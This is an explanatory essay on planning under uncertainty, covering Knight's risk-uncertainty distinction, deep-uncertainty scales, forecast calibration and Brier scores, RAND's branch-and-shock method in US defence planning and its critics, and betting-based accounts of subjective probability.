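# Branching Points and Deep Uncertainty in Planning: When Scenarios Can Be Given Probabilities and When They Cannot

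## What the distinction is and the terms it needs

Planning under uncertainty means choosing what to do now when the result depends on things that have not happened yet. Engineers, central banks, armies and health agencies all do it, in two broad ways. They can estimate how likely each possible future is and pick the plan that does best on average, or they can leave the likelihoods aside and look for a plan that gives acceptable results in many different futures. Which approach suits a problem depends largely on the kind of uncertainty the planner faces, and economists and planners have argued for about a century over how to classify those kinds.

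The planning director of an electricity company must decide whether to build a gas-fired power station that will run for forty years. Next year the national legislature will vote on a carbon tax. The director knows the date, knows that the bill will either pass or fail, can follow the polls, and can draw up a budget for each result. Over the forty years, somebody may also invent a way of making or storing electricity that no engineer has yet thought of. The director can be fairly sure that something of the sort will turn up, but cannot describe it, date it, or budget for it.

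The vote is a branching point, a turning point that planners can name in advance and whose possible outcomes are known. Each outcome is a branch. A shock is a disruptive event that nobody expected, or that people had imagined but not planned for in detail. The pairing of branches and shocks comes from a scheme that RAND, an American research institute, drew up for US defence planning after the Cold War. The new invention might arrive as a shock, but the lasting damage to the company would come from a trend break, a lasting change in the process behind a series of data. After a trend break, extending the old trend is misleading. If households start making their own power, decades of records in which demand rose with income are no longer a guide to future demand. Shocks and trend breaks can occur separately. A storm that cuts the power for a week is a shock, but demand then returns to its old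 path. Better insulation, spreading slowly from house to house, can break the trend without a shock.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely each outcome is, that someone can later check. "The bill has a 60% chance of passing" is a forecast. A scenario is a course of events that planners use to test a plan, with or without a probability, such as "suppose the bill passes and the price of gas doubles." The horizon is how far ahead a forecast or plan extends, which here is one year for the vote and forty years for the power station.

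### Listing the outcomes and giving them odds

The vote and the invention differ both in whether anybody can list the possible outcomes and in whether anybody can give those outcomes probabilities that informed people would accept. These two abilities are easy to confuse because the examples differ in both, but a planner can have either without the other.

| | Accepted probabilities | No accepted probabilities |
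|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes on a list** | Whether it rains tomorrow | Whether a friend wins, loses or settles a lawsuit over a new kind of contract |
| **Outcomes on no list** | Which odd household emergency comes next year, when past bills show how often one comes | What work a small child will do as an adult, if nobody has yet invented the occupation |

Everyone agrees on the three possible endings of the lawsuit, but the courts have decided hardly any similar cases, and three good lawyers may give quite different probabilities. With the household emergency, the specific events are hard to list in advance, but the chance of a large bill may be possible to estimate. No family would list "wasps' nest blocks the boiler flue", yet ten years of bank statements may show a large unplanned bill in eight of those years.

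The household case also shows that whether outcomes can be fully listed depends on how finely they are described. "Some large bill" and "no large bill" make a complete list, and those outcomes have frequencies, while the particular bills cannot all be listed. Anyone can complete a list by adding "anything else", and can sometimes give that entry a reasonable probability, but nobody can write a detailed plan for it. The family can set aside savings in proportion to how often emergencies come, but it cannot book the right tradesman in advance.

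The familiar phrases "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" blur these distinctions because writers use them differently. Econbrowser's *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019), a guest post on an economics blog, describes a World Bank scheme for emerging economies in which known unknowns are risks with a known distribution, meaning a known probability for each outcome. Unknown unknowns are cases where nobody has any prior idea of the distribution's shape, or even whether there is one. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, divide events into the knowable and the unknowable, and use "unknown unknowns" only for the unknowable. The lawsuit doesn't fit neatly into the World Bank scheme, because its possible outcomes are known but their probabilities aren't. Barth and Schreft would presumably call it knowable. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect other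 terms for failures to list every possibility: "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" from economics, "state space uncertainty" from philosophy and "bolts from the blue" from the study of management.

### Knight's line and Keynes's examples

The American economist Frank Knight approached the problem by asking why businesses earn profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) argued that if business people knew every alternative and its probability, their losses would become a cost like any other, and competition would eliminate profit. Champagne makers, for example, lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they add the loss to the price. Nobody can say whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer who covers thousands of buildings can turn the danger into a fixed annual charge.

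Knight proposed the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases where they do not. He held that people usually lack this knowledge because the situation is too nearly unique to group with others. For example, a manufacturer considering enlarging a factory makes an estimate, but has no set of similar enlargements from which to calculate the chance of success.

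Knight's line seems to fall mainly between having probabilities and lacking them. The manufacturer can list the outcomes well enough (the new capacity pays or it does not), and Knight still counts the case as uncertainty. Townsend et al. (2024), working from the book and from his other writings, instead take his "true uncertainty" to concern what is possible or impossible, which is close to the listing question. Knight gives this reading some support when he adds to his catalogue of uncertainties, almost as an afterthought, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that one can hardly call them errors of judgment, which is a fair description of a shock.

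Knight also conceded that whether an uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how someone acts on a single case treated in isolation. The person expresses an opinion as a fraction and acts on it as on any other odds. The distinction matters once there are many cases to pool, because pooling removes a risk but reduces an uncertainty much less. This allows the view that a planner with one power station to build can always give a probability, which Daniel Ellsberg later tested with his urns.

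The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) drew a similar line in *The General Theory of Employment*, a defence of his theory. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in the society of 1970. He held that for these there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

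The examples differ in the range of outcomes they allow. A war either happens or does not, so there are only two. The price of copper could land anywhere in a wide range. The standing of the wealthy in 1970 might take forms that nobody in 1937 could have described. Most of the examples lie decades ahead, but distance in time does not explain the uncertainty in every case, because the war began within three years.

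People still have to act under uncertainty, and Keynes described how they do it. They rely on the present as a guide to the future more than past experience warrants, assume that current prices and opinion correctly sum up future prospects, and copy one another. Because the resulting views have little basis, they can change suddenly and violently. Relying on the present in this way also leaves planners exposed to trend breaks.

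### Deep uncertainty and its levels

The modern term is wider than Knight's. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, speak of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

1. the model, meaning how the main forces at work affect one another;
2. the probabilities of the uncertain quantities in that model;
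3. the value to place on the different outcomes.

The electricity company could face any of these disagreements. Its engineers may dispute whether demand follows income or prices. They may agree on a model but disagree about the probability that the price of gas doubles. Or they may agree on both but differ over how many hours of blackout to accept for a lower bill. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the institute's current summary of the field, keeps the definition in almost the same words.

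Under this definition, two confident experts who give different odds are enough to make an uncertainty deep, even if one of them is right. The definition also covers values as well as the course of events, so a planner could have excellent odds and still be deeply uncertain about what to do. Branching points and deep uncertainty can occur together, as in the lawsuit, which has a short list of branches with deeply uncertain odds.

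Other writers use a scale instead of a single dividing line. In *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, a 1997 article for business managers, Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie complain that executives treat the future as either predictable or impossible to predict, and they set out four levels of uncertainty. At level 1, a single forecast is good enough, as when an airline decides how to respond to a low-cost rival. At level 2, there are a few distinct outcomes, and analysis may help to establish their probabilities. Their example resembles the director's vote. In late 1995, American long-distance telephone companies were waiting to see whether Congress would pass a bill to deregulate the industry. At level 3, there is a range of possible outcomes but no distinct ones within it. A European company entering India might learn only that between 10% and 30% of customers will buy its goods. At level 4, not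 even a range can be identified. Companies considering Russia in 1992 could not outline the future property laws, and a political assassination or a currency default could have upset any plan. The article treats level 4 as rare and usually temporary; by 1997, entering Russia had become a level 3 problem for most industries.

Courtney and colleagues use probabilities only up to level 2. At level 3, they argue, nobody can draw up a complete list of scenarios with probabilities, so nobody can calculate an expected value (the sum of each outcome's value times its probability). Their reason is not quite convincing, because statisticians often put probabilities on continuous ranges, such as rainfall or length of life. The company entering India lacks a good record of similar launches, and with one it could assign probabilities across the range.

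In their 2013 encyclopedia entry *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel use five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. As in the four-level scale, numerical probabilities stop after level 2, but knowledge then falls off more gradually. At level 3 people can still rank the alternatives by likelihood, as a planner might rank three growth paths for air travel. At level 4 they can list the alternatives but cannot rank them or cannot agree on a ranking. At level 5 they know only that they do not know. This scale distinguishes more clearly than the four-level one between having a list of alternatives without probabilities and having no list at all. Both scales run along a single line, however, and the household emergency has no fixed place on either, since it is at level 2 for someone deciding how much to save but at level 5 for someone trying to name the next emergency.

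### Where probabilities come from, and how to check them

Much of the disagreement about when scenarios can be given probabilities is about what counts as a probability. Some probabilities are frequencies, such as the share of past bills with similar support that passed. Some come from a model, as when a gambler works out the odds of a six from the symmetry of the die, or a weather service runs a computer model many times from slightly different starting points and counts the runs with rain. Others are personal judgments, such as a lobbyist's estimate that a bill has a 70% chance of passing. Knight made roughly this division in 1921, using "a priori" probability for the die, "statistical" probability for fires, and "estimates" for business decisions.

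Mises Daily, a publication in the tradition of the economist Ludwig von Mises, sets out the strictest view, that an event has a probability only if it can be compared with others of the same class. On that view, the director's vote has no probability. Walker and colleagues report a much looser usage, from the systems analyst E. S. Quade, that counts personal probabilities as well as frequencies. A planner who adopts Quade's usage can assign a probability to almost any event, but will need a way to tell good estimates from bad ones.

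Whether frequencies can supply a probability depends on the reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar enough to provide a rate. A badly chosen class can mislead. Knight repeats an example from the statistics textbooks of his day, in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population of the United States. This didn't show that the islands were healthy, because the general population included infants and old people and the army did not. A narrower class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them, and Knight points out that perfectly identical cases would all end the same way, so no probability would be left. Conversely, anyone can build a class by accepting a loose enough similarity. He concludes that statistics and estimates differ only in degree, which considerably softens his own distinction. It is then more useful to argue about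 whether a particular class is good enough for a particular decision.

Personal judgments can have a reference class too. Knight observed that people group a person's past decisions together and use that record to judge the person's next opinion, at least within a given field. The modern form of this idea is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, it rains about 70% of the time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gave an early table comparing forecast probabilities with outcomes, using 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters put the chance below 20%, but only half the time when they put it at 80% or more. The forecasts helped distinguish rainy days from dry ones, but the high ones were much too confident.

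Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, also wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. For an event that either happens or does not, let *p* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score adds the squared error for "happens" to the squared error for "does not happen", and averages the sum over all *n* forecasts:

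Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ [(*p* − *o*)² + ((1 − *p*) − (1 − *o*))²]

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. (Many later writers keep only one of the two squares, which halves every score.) If a forecaster says 70% and it rains, the score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If the day stays dry, it is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% gets the lowest expected score by saying so. That score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42, compared with 0.60 for saying 100% and 0.50 for saying 50%.

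Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In the ten real forecasts that Brier worked through, it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts got a better (lower) score of 0.19 because they partly distinguished the wet days from the dry ones.

All of this depends on being able to check forecasts against outcomes. A weather forecaster gets a new result every day. Over a career, the director could build up a respectable record of forecasting votes, but that would be little evidence of skill at forecasting gas prices. The director would also retire before a second forty-year forecast could be scored.

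## US defence planning after the Cold War: the expected future, branches and shocks

Armed forces plan as far ahead as the power station's planners, and they have even fewer chances to check their forecasts. A fighter aircraft may serve for decades, while large wars are rare. Conetta and Knight (1998), in *Dueling with Uncertainty*, count three major regional wars for the United States since 1945, or one every fifteen to twenty years. With so few cases, nobody could tell whether a planner who put the chance of a major regional war next year at 5% was well calibrated.

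During the Cold War, American planners could partly avoid the problem because a single adversary dominated their work. As that adversary weakened, Paul Davis and colleagues at RAND proposed dividing the future into parts and planning for each part differently.

### The scripted war

From the early 1960s the US Department of Defense measured its forces by the number of wars they could fight at once. Davis, Gompert and Kugler (1997), in *Strategic Appraisal 1997*, trace the standard from two and a half wars in the 1960s to one and a half in the 1970s, then to a global war with the Soviet Union, and finally to two "major regional conflicts". Planners tested their forces against detailed scripts. In a typical one, Iraq invaded Kuwait, North Korea then invaded South Korea, and a timetable set when American troops set out and when they began to fight.

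Davis, Gompert and Kugler call this threat-based planning. They concede that Congress could understand it and that it gave the army, navy and air force a common standard. It had also done little harm while the enemy was the Soviet Union, because forces large enough for that war had considerable flexibility to fight others. Against smaller enemies, planning from a script could produce forces that would arrive too late in an actual war, even if they arrived just in time in the script.

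To show the danger, they simulated a war with Iraq under about 100,000 combinations of assumptions, an approach that water planners later took much further. In one group of 240 runs, Iraq had mined the Strait of Hormuz and threatened Saudi ports and airfields. Unless the United States began sending forces roughly a week before the fighting, its first units had to clear mines and secure ports, which gave the Iraqi army nearly another week to advance. Planners who used only the script's deployment date would have missed this weakness.

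### A different plan for each part of the future

Davis had sketched an alternative at a conference in September 1989, about six weeks before the Berlin Wall opened. *National Security Planning in an Era of Uncertainty* (Davis, 1989) described a core picture of the future surrounded by uncertainties, and proposed a core strategy, a strategy for shaping the environment and a hedging strategy. Davis set out a fuller version, called uncertainty-sensitive planning, in a 2012 review for RAND. Planners describe the "no-surprises future", the one they expect if nothing unusual happens, and list the known branches. They then imagine as wide a range of possible shocks as they can, good and bad.

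The Quadrennial Defense Review, which Congress required to examine strategy and forces, gives examples of how planners can handle each part of the future. In *Report of the Quadrennial Defense Review* (Cohen, 1997), Secretary of Defense William Cohen described the no-surprises future. He expected continuing danger from Iraq, Iran and North Korea, a further spread of advanced weapons, and no rival able to challenge the United States worldwide before 2015. The core strategy is the plan for this expected future.

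Planners write a contingent plan in advance for each branch. The navy intended to buy 548 improved F/A-18 fighters and then move to a new aircraft, the Joint Strike Fighter. If the new aircraft took longer to develop, the navy could buy up to 785 of the improved F/A-18s. Another branch was whether the Russian parliament would ratify START II, a treaty reducing nuclear weapons. Cohen kept the larger force that an earlier treaty allowed while the parliament deliberated, and estimated that keeping it for another year would cost $64 million.

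Cohen gave no probabilities in either case. A planner can write a contingent plan without them, because the plan takes effect only once the planner knows which branch has occurred. Probabilities matter when preparation requires spending money beforehand, because the planner must then decide how much to spend on a branch that may never occur.

Shocks call for hedges, which are measures taken now, at some expense, to limit the harm from events that nobody can plan for in detail. Davis's examples of past shocks are the fall of the shah of Iran, the disintegration of the Soviet Union, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the attacks of September 11, 2001. The hedges include reserve forces, vigorous research and development, and thinking through how to handle various crises. RAND's "Day After" exercises are one way to think through a crisis. Officials play the decision-maker as a crisis looms, then after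 it has happened with terrible results, and finally back in the present, where they must choose how to prevent or soften it.

Through environment shaping, the United States hopes to make good futures more likely and wars less likely by stationing troops abroad, training foreign officers and strengthening alliances. Planners usually estimate the chance of a war and then choose forces, but if the forces affect that chance, the two have to be considered together. Shaping can also backfire. In *Strategic Issues and Options for the Quadrennial Defense Review*, Davis, Kugler and Hillestad (1997) cite Iran as a place where it did, and attribute the loss of American bases in the Philippines to resentment of foreign interference.

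### Starting from the plan instead of the world

A sister method, assumption-based planning, grew up separately at RAND. RAND developed it mainly for the mid- and long-term planning of US Army clients. It starts with an existing plan and hands it to fierce critics, who proceed in four steps:

1. They study the plan.
2. They find the assumptions on which it depends, including those its writers never stated.
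3. They ask how each assumption could fail.
4. They choose signposts, measurements to watch because they show which future is arriving.

The director's plan for the power station assumes that households will keep buying electricity from the company, though perhaps nobody has written this down. A critic would point out this assumption and suggest counting the homes that install their own generators. If the count rises quickly, the director should review the plan, whatever invention caused the rise.

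The method therefore gives some protection against events that nobody has listed, since a plan has a limited number of important assumptions, while the events that could break them have no obvious limit. But somebody still has to notice the assumption, and the signpost has to move early enough for the planner to respond, which it does not do when an attack comes without warning.

The Department of Defense adopted a broader successor, capabilities-based planning, in 2001. Under this approach, planners seek abilities that will be useful across a wide range of wars and circumstances, within a budget, rather than the exact forces for one named war. They might ask how quickly a small force with precision weapons can reach a distant country, since that ability would help against several possible invaders. The 1997 list of test cases from Davis, Gompert and Kugler included Iran closing the Strait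 of Hormuz, China attacking Taiwan, Russia attacking Ukraine, and civil war in Cuba. Each case had countless variations in warning time, allies, weather and tactics.

They proposed to judge forces by the share of these variations in which the United States would win, with priority for the most important ones. This share depends on which variations analysts test, so it is not a probability of winning, although it is easy to mistake for one. If analysts fill half the test set with wars that begin without warning, fast-moving forces will score well even if such wars are improbable. When analysts decide which variations are most important, they are partly judging likelihood, but they don't state that judgment as a number that anyone could check.

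### Foreseen branches, unlikely shocks

A branch that Davis calls "known" can still lack accepted odds, as the lawsuit over a new kind of contract did. Even the list of possible outcomes can be wrong, as the START II vote shows. The Russian parliament ratified the treaty in 2000, but with conditions, and it never came into force.

Davis does not rule out subjective probabilities. In the 2012 review, he includes "soundly determined subjective probabilities" in normal uncertainty, for which ordinary methods are enough. Some RAND studies in this tradition, including one on risks to the Air Force, used such probabilities in detail, while others did not use them.

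Davis makes a stronger claim about shocks. Each shock on the list seems unlikely, but at least one of them is very likely to happen, and nobody knows which. Cohen made a similar argument about what the review called "wild cards", such as the takeover of a friendly government or the loss of access to important bases. Cohen wrote that one or more of them was more likely to occur than none.

Suppose that a list contains twenty shocks, that each has a 3% chance of happening during the planning period, and that they are independent, so that one makes no other more or less likely. The chance that none happens is 0.97 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 54%. The chance of at least one is therefore

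1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

This combined probability is high given that each event seems negligible, but it falls just short of Cohen's "more likely than not". It would take 23 such shocks to pass 50% and 76 to reach 90%, a fair reading of "very likely". The claim depends on how many shocks are listed and how probable each one is, and neither Davis nor Cohen gives the individual probabilities.

The chance of at least one shock also depends on whether the shocks are independent. It would be only 3% if a common cause always made all twenty happen together, and 60% if no two could ever happen in the same period. Real shocks lie somewhere between these extremes. The collapse of one government, for example, may make a neighbour's collapse more likely.

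The total still helps planners choose a hedge. Equipment useful against only one of the twenty shocks has a 3% chance of being needed, while a reserve force useful against any of them has a 46% chance. If both would do the same good when needed, it is worth paying about fifteen times as much for the reserve. This is a reason to buy general hedges, but only a very weak reason to fund a separate programme for every shock on the list. That distinction became important when critics attacked the method.

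### How much a planner needs to know about the odds

For many decisions a rough idea of the odds is enough. Suppose the electricity company can build a large station now, or build a small one and extend it later if demand is high. The figures below are in millions, net of all costs. The last column shows a shock that nobody has listed, which makes the station worthless before any extension, so the company loses its initial investment.

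| | High demand | Low demand | Unlisted shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build large now** | 100 | −20 | −100 |
| **Build small, extend later** | 80 | 20 | −60 |

Leave the shock aside for the moment, and let *p* be the probability of high demand. The expected value of building large is 100*p* − 20(1 − *p*), and that of building small is 80*p* + 20(1 − *p*). They are equal when

120*p* − 20 = 60*p* + 20, so *p* = 2/3.

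This is the break-even probability. The company should build large if *p* is above two-thirds and start small if it is below. The director only needs to know which side of two-thirds *p* is on. Even if one adviser puts the probability of high demand at 30% and another at 55%, the company should start small under either estimate.

Advisers who put the probability at 60% and 75% disagree about what to build, but the wrong choice makes little difference to expected value. If the true probability is 60%, building large has an expected value of 52 and building small 56, so the wrong choice lowers expected value by 4. If it is 75%, the wrong choice lowers it by 5. The choice is hardest near the break-even point, where a mistake also loses the least on average.

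The director cannot say what the shock would be, but if one comes, the company loses 60 with a small station and 100 with a large one, so starting small saves 40. If demand is high, starting small costs the company 20, because it has to extend the small station instead of having built a large one.

Let *s* be the probability of the shock, and let *p* now mean the probability of high demand if no shock occurs. The break-even point rises to

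*p* = 2 / [3(1 − *s*)].

With a 10% chance of the shock, the company should build large only if *p* is above 74%, and with a 20% chance, only if *p* is above 83%. Once the chance of the shock reaches one-third, building large is never better, even if high demand is otherwise certain.

If the director refuses to put a number on something nobody can describe, they can instead calculate how probable the shock would have to be to change the decision. If *p* is 80%, building large is ahead by 8 when there is no shock and behind by 40 when there is one, so the decision changes only if the shock's probability exceeds one in six. The director can then ask whether a ruinous surprise is anything like that likely. People may find this easier to answer than an open question about the odds, but it still requires a judgment. Ellsberg's urns raise the problem of whether a person can always make one.

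The small station hedges against only one kind of surprise. An unlisted event could push demand far above anything in the table, and the company might then regret not building the large one. Davis's instruction to list good shocks as well as bad ones is useful here because it stops planners from assuming that every surprise favours caution.

### What reached the 1997 review

Davis later wrote that an application of the approach contributed significantly to the thinking in the Quadrennial Defense Review. He dates the review to 1996, but it began that December, and Cohen published the report in May 1997.

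Good evidence suggests that RAND's ideas at least reached senior defence officials. Davis and colleagues briefed them at RAND's Washington office on 13 and 14 December 1996, during the review's opening phase. They recommended judging forces by their ability to fight varied wars, shape the international environment and adapt to later changes. The strategy that Cohen published five months later had three parts, "shape", "respond" and "prepare now". These closely match RAND's recommendations, but Davis is not an independent source on the influence of this work, and Cohen's predecessor, William Perry, had already been speaking of preventing conflicts as well as winning them.

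The forces changed less than the language used to describe the plan. Cohen kept ten active army divisions, twelve aircraft carrier groups and the requirement to be able to win two major wars at nearly the same time. He considered one path that put preparing for present dangers first and another that put future dangers first, and chose a course between them. The plan assumed that military spending would stay roughly constant, "barring a major crisis".

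The crisis came with the attack of September 2001. Cohen had warned that terrorism would threaten Americans at home, but not of this particular attack. It was still a shock, which shows that listing a danger in advance gives little protection.

### The charge that uncertainty replaced the enemy

Conetta and Knight, writing for the Project on Defense Alternatives, saw the new methods as a way to keep spending high after the Soviet Union collapsed, and called the methods' proponents "uncertainty hawks". At the time of the collapse, a defence industry newsletter had predicted that the Pentagon's budget would fall to $150 billion by 1996. Cohen planned to hold it at about $250 billion. By Conetta and Knight's figures, the United States spent two-thirds as much as its potential enemies in 1986 and 76% more than them in 1995.

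Conetta and Knight object that under this method a danger needs only to be possible to be listed. James Winnefeld, another RAND analyst, had urged planners to escape the "tyranny of scenario plausibility". Conetta and Knight reply that even rough probabilities matter, because they show how much evidence there is, or whether there is any. A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. If a war requires five steps, each with a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five happening is only 17%. Each step may still seem reasonable to a listener who isn't told about the many points at which events could have ended peacefully.

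They also see the weakness in the wild-card argument. Planners may know that one card will probably turn up without knowing which, so a country that wants a specific defence against it must pay for defences against them all. The argument for general hedges still holds, but a list of wild cards cannot justify particular ships or aircraft.

RAND's documents give the charge some support. Davis and colleagues told officials that the forces needed for fighting had shrunk as threats disappeared, but those needed for shaping the environment had not. They concluded that shaping alone justified forces of about the existing size. They acknowledged that this rested on subjective judgments, and mentioned as an advantage that the broader standard would strengthen the case for whatever force the department chose. A sceptic could fairly ask what evidence would have led them to a smaller force. Another critical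 analysis of the review, from Foreign Policy In Focus, argues more generally that weakening the link between military power and compelling threats makes it harder to set limits.

Conetta and Knight apply something close to a break-even test to the two-war requirement. They estimate that the ability to fight a second war costs perhaps $50 billion a year, or $3 trillion over sixty years, and that two such wars might coincide only once in that time. The spending is worthwhile only if responding late to the second war would cause harm on that scale. They accept that a late response would have done so during the Cold War, but not in a war with Iraq or North Korea.

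Their estimate of how often wars coincide comes from years in which the United States was strong enough to discourage a second attacker. Another chapter of *Strategic Appraisal 1997* argues that giving up a major combat ability would probably make the corresponding threat more likely. If so, those years are a poor basis for estimating how often wars would coincide if US forces were smaller. But this argument can be used to defend almost any budget, since every quiet year can be taken as proof that the forces worked.

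Conetta and Knight counted the defence of Ukraine against Russia among the far-fetched scenarios that RAND analysts favoured, but Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022. In the same passage they mentioned contention with Germany and a war of Iraq and Syria against Turkey, neither of which has happened. A long list of unlikely shocks can be expected to include one that happens, but in 1998 that would not have helped anyone decide which one to take seriously.

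Michael Fitzsimmons, a defence analyst, made the related argument in a 2006 article that stressing uncertainty lets planners avoid judging what is likely. Somebody still has to divide the money, and a department that spends heavily on missile defence and lightly on peacekeeping has ranked its dangers, even if only implicitly. Critics cannot examine that ranking unless it is stated. Before the next review, in 2001, the Strategic Studies Institute, part of the US Army War College, had already reported that some analysts were questioning the new approach of using capabilities instead of existing threats to decide what forces to build.

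Fitzsimmons's 2019 monograph for the Strategic Studies Institute, *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon*, describes talk of profound uncertainty as "something of a mantra" among military and civilian leaders. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the world of 2015 the least predictable in his forty years of service, and his successor called 2016 the most uncertain time since the Second World War. Such statements are hard to test and don't help anyone decide what to buy.

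### Budgets, priorities and portfolios

Davis and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. Davis, Gompert and Kugler wrote that demanding unlimited adaptiveness would amount to asking for a blank cheque, so planning has to begin with objectives. In *Rethinking Defense Planning* (2007), Davis likewise wanted flexible forces within a budget that makes choices necessary. By his own account, the Pentagon's early capabilities-based planning fell short of this because officials refused to discuss particular adversaries and often put off the choices the budget required.

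Planners can set priorities without numerical odds by sorting threats according to their characteristics. The same chapter of *Strategic Appraisal 1997* that argues for keeping combat abilities uses three: whether a country's policies conflict with American aims, whether it has or may acquire the military means to pursue them, and whether its actions could threaten important American interests. Countries with all three warrant detailed plans, those with two warrant hedges, and most of the rest can wait. The test excludes friendly countries, even strong ones, and gives critics something specific to dispute.

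RAND's main method for choosing among strategies was portfolio analysis, which compares whole strategies by what they achieve, risk and cost. In the December 1996 briefing, Davis and colleagues scored four options from 1 to 5 on fighting two wars, shaping the environment and adapting later, first at the full budget and then with 15% less. Continuing as before scored badly under the lower budget. They expected a 15% cut in money to become a 30% cut in forces, because the services would shrink familiar units instead of redesigning them. An option that reorganised the forces around new technology came out best, though they admitted that it was "essentially 'wired' to be the winner".

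The method lets anyone see the costs and challenge a score, which is harder to do with a general appeal to uncertainty. But the scores and their weights come from judgment. In an illustration from the 2012 review, the most expensive option costs twice as much as the next, and looks attractive or wasteful depending on an official's beliefs. The illustration's overall scores give three scenarios equal weight, which is itself a judgment about how likely and how important they are.

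*Setting Global Defense Strategy in the Face of Uncertainty* (Gompert, Davis and colleagues, 2008) makes these judgments more visible. It compares the strategies of fighting insurgents with American troops, helping local forces to fight them, and focusing on the rise of China. Each strategy starts from a stated belief about which danger is greatest, and the comparison shows what would happen to the other dangers if leaders acted on that belief. This partly answers Fitzsimmons's objection, although the study assigns no probabilities to these beliefs and its published scores are only illustrative.

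The two camps are closest to agreement on the danger of a new superpower. Conetta and Knight favour planning by signposts. They argue that a rival would take many years to emerge, and that the United States could watch for the signs and rebuild its forces in time. Davis, Gompert and Kugler object that forces cannot change quickly without years of preparation. The two sides could settle much of the dispute by comparing how much warning the signs would give with how long new forces would take to prepare. Waiting is safe only if the warning time is longer, and estimating the two times does not require the probability that a rival will appear.

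The Pentagon found it hard to keep uncertainty in its plans. In 2002 it set up a joint process for producing scenarios, partly to move away from planning around the pairing of Iraq and North Korea. Fitzsimmons's study for the Strategic Studies Institute finds that the process helped develop particular capabilities and programmes but influenced strategy much less than its founders intended. The memoirs of three defence secretaries who served while it was running never mention it. One reason, described by Popper (2022) in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, is that all the armed services have to negotiate and approve the scenarios, and after that nobody wants to reopen them, especially if a new assumption might threaten a service's favourite programme. Planners then stop considering uncertainties left out of the approved set, much as they did under the old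 scripts.

Some of the most expensive mistakes of those years concerned the invasion of Iraq, a war the United States chose to begin. Gompert and colleagues write that the country grossly underestimated the costs and risks of invading, and Popper adds that it won the battle easily without thinking enough about what would follow. A longer list of outside shocks would not have helped much, because the plan depended on an assumption about Iraq after the victory. RAND had by then spent years teaching assumption-based planning, which is meant to make planners state and test such assumptions.

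## Ellsberg's urns: can a probability always be given?

To use a break-even test, a planner needs to judge only whether a probability lies above or below some value, but that still requires having a probability to compare. Knight allowed that someone facing a single decision will act on an opinion much as on any other odds. Several twentieth-century mathematicians and philosophers went further, arguing that anyone who chooses consistently between bets has a probability for every event, whether or not any statistics exist. The best-known challenge to their argument is a puzzle about coloured balls in an urn.

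### Reading probabilities from bets

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure a belief by how far a person will act on it. If someone will stake $1 to win $2 on an event, but will accept no worse odds, the event has a probability of one-third for that person, because that is the probability at which the bet breaks even. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same view. On this view, Knight's manufacturer does have a probability that the larger factory will pay, and an observer could find it by offering bets.

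The odds must also be consistent with each other. Suppose the director of the electricity company thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the carbon tax passes, and 50 cents is a fair price for one that pays $1 if it fails. A trader can sell the director both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one of them will pay, so the director loses 10 cents whatever the legislature does. If the prices were 40 and 50 cents, the trader would buy both tickets from the director for 90 cents and be certain to gain 10 cents. The director avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1, as the probabilities of passing and failing must. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, which Hajek defines as a set of bets at prices that guarantee a net loss. They call odds that allow one incoherent.

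In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage (1972) worked from choices instead of prices. His example is a man about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. An observer offers him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones in any case, so that his breakfast does not affect his answer. If he names the brown egg, he considers it at least as likely to be good as the white one. Savage proved that a person whose choices obey a short list of rules acts as though they had a probability for every event and chose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome.

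The rule that matters most here is the sure-thing principle. A businessman is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting to find out. The principle implies that if two options give the same result when some event happens, that result should not affect the choice between them.

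Savage used the rules mainly to check his own decisions. Someone may think that all 32 sequences of five coin tosses are equally likely, and also that getting four or five heads is more likely than getting heads on the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because if the first is right, the two events have probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32. The theory doesn't determine which opinion to give up.

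The betting argument assumes that a person must always take one side or the other of any bet. Binmore (2017) points this out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* and doubts that any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound to do so. The director could buy the "passes" ticket at 40 cents or less, sell it at 70 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. If the director prices the "fails" ticket to match, no trader can make a certain profit from them, yet their prices give a range instead of a single probability.

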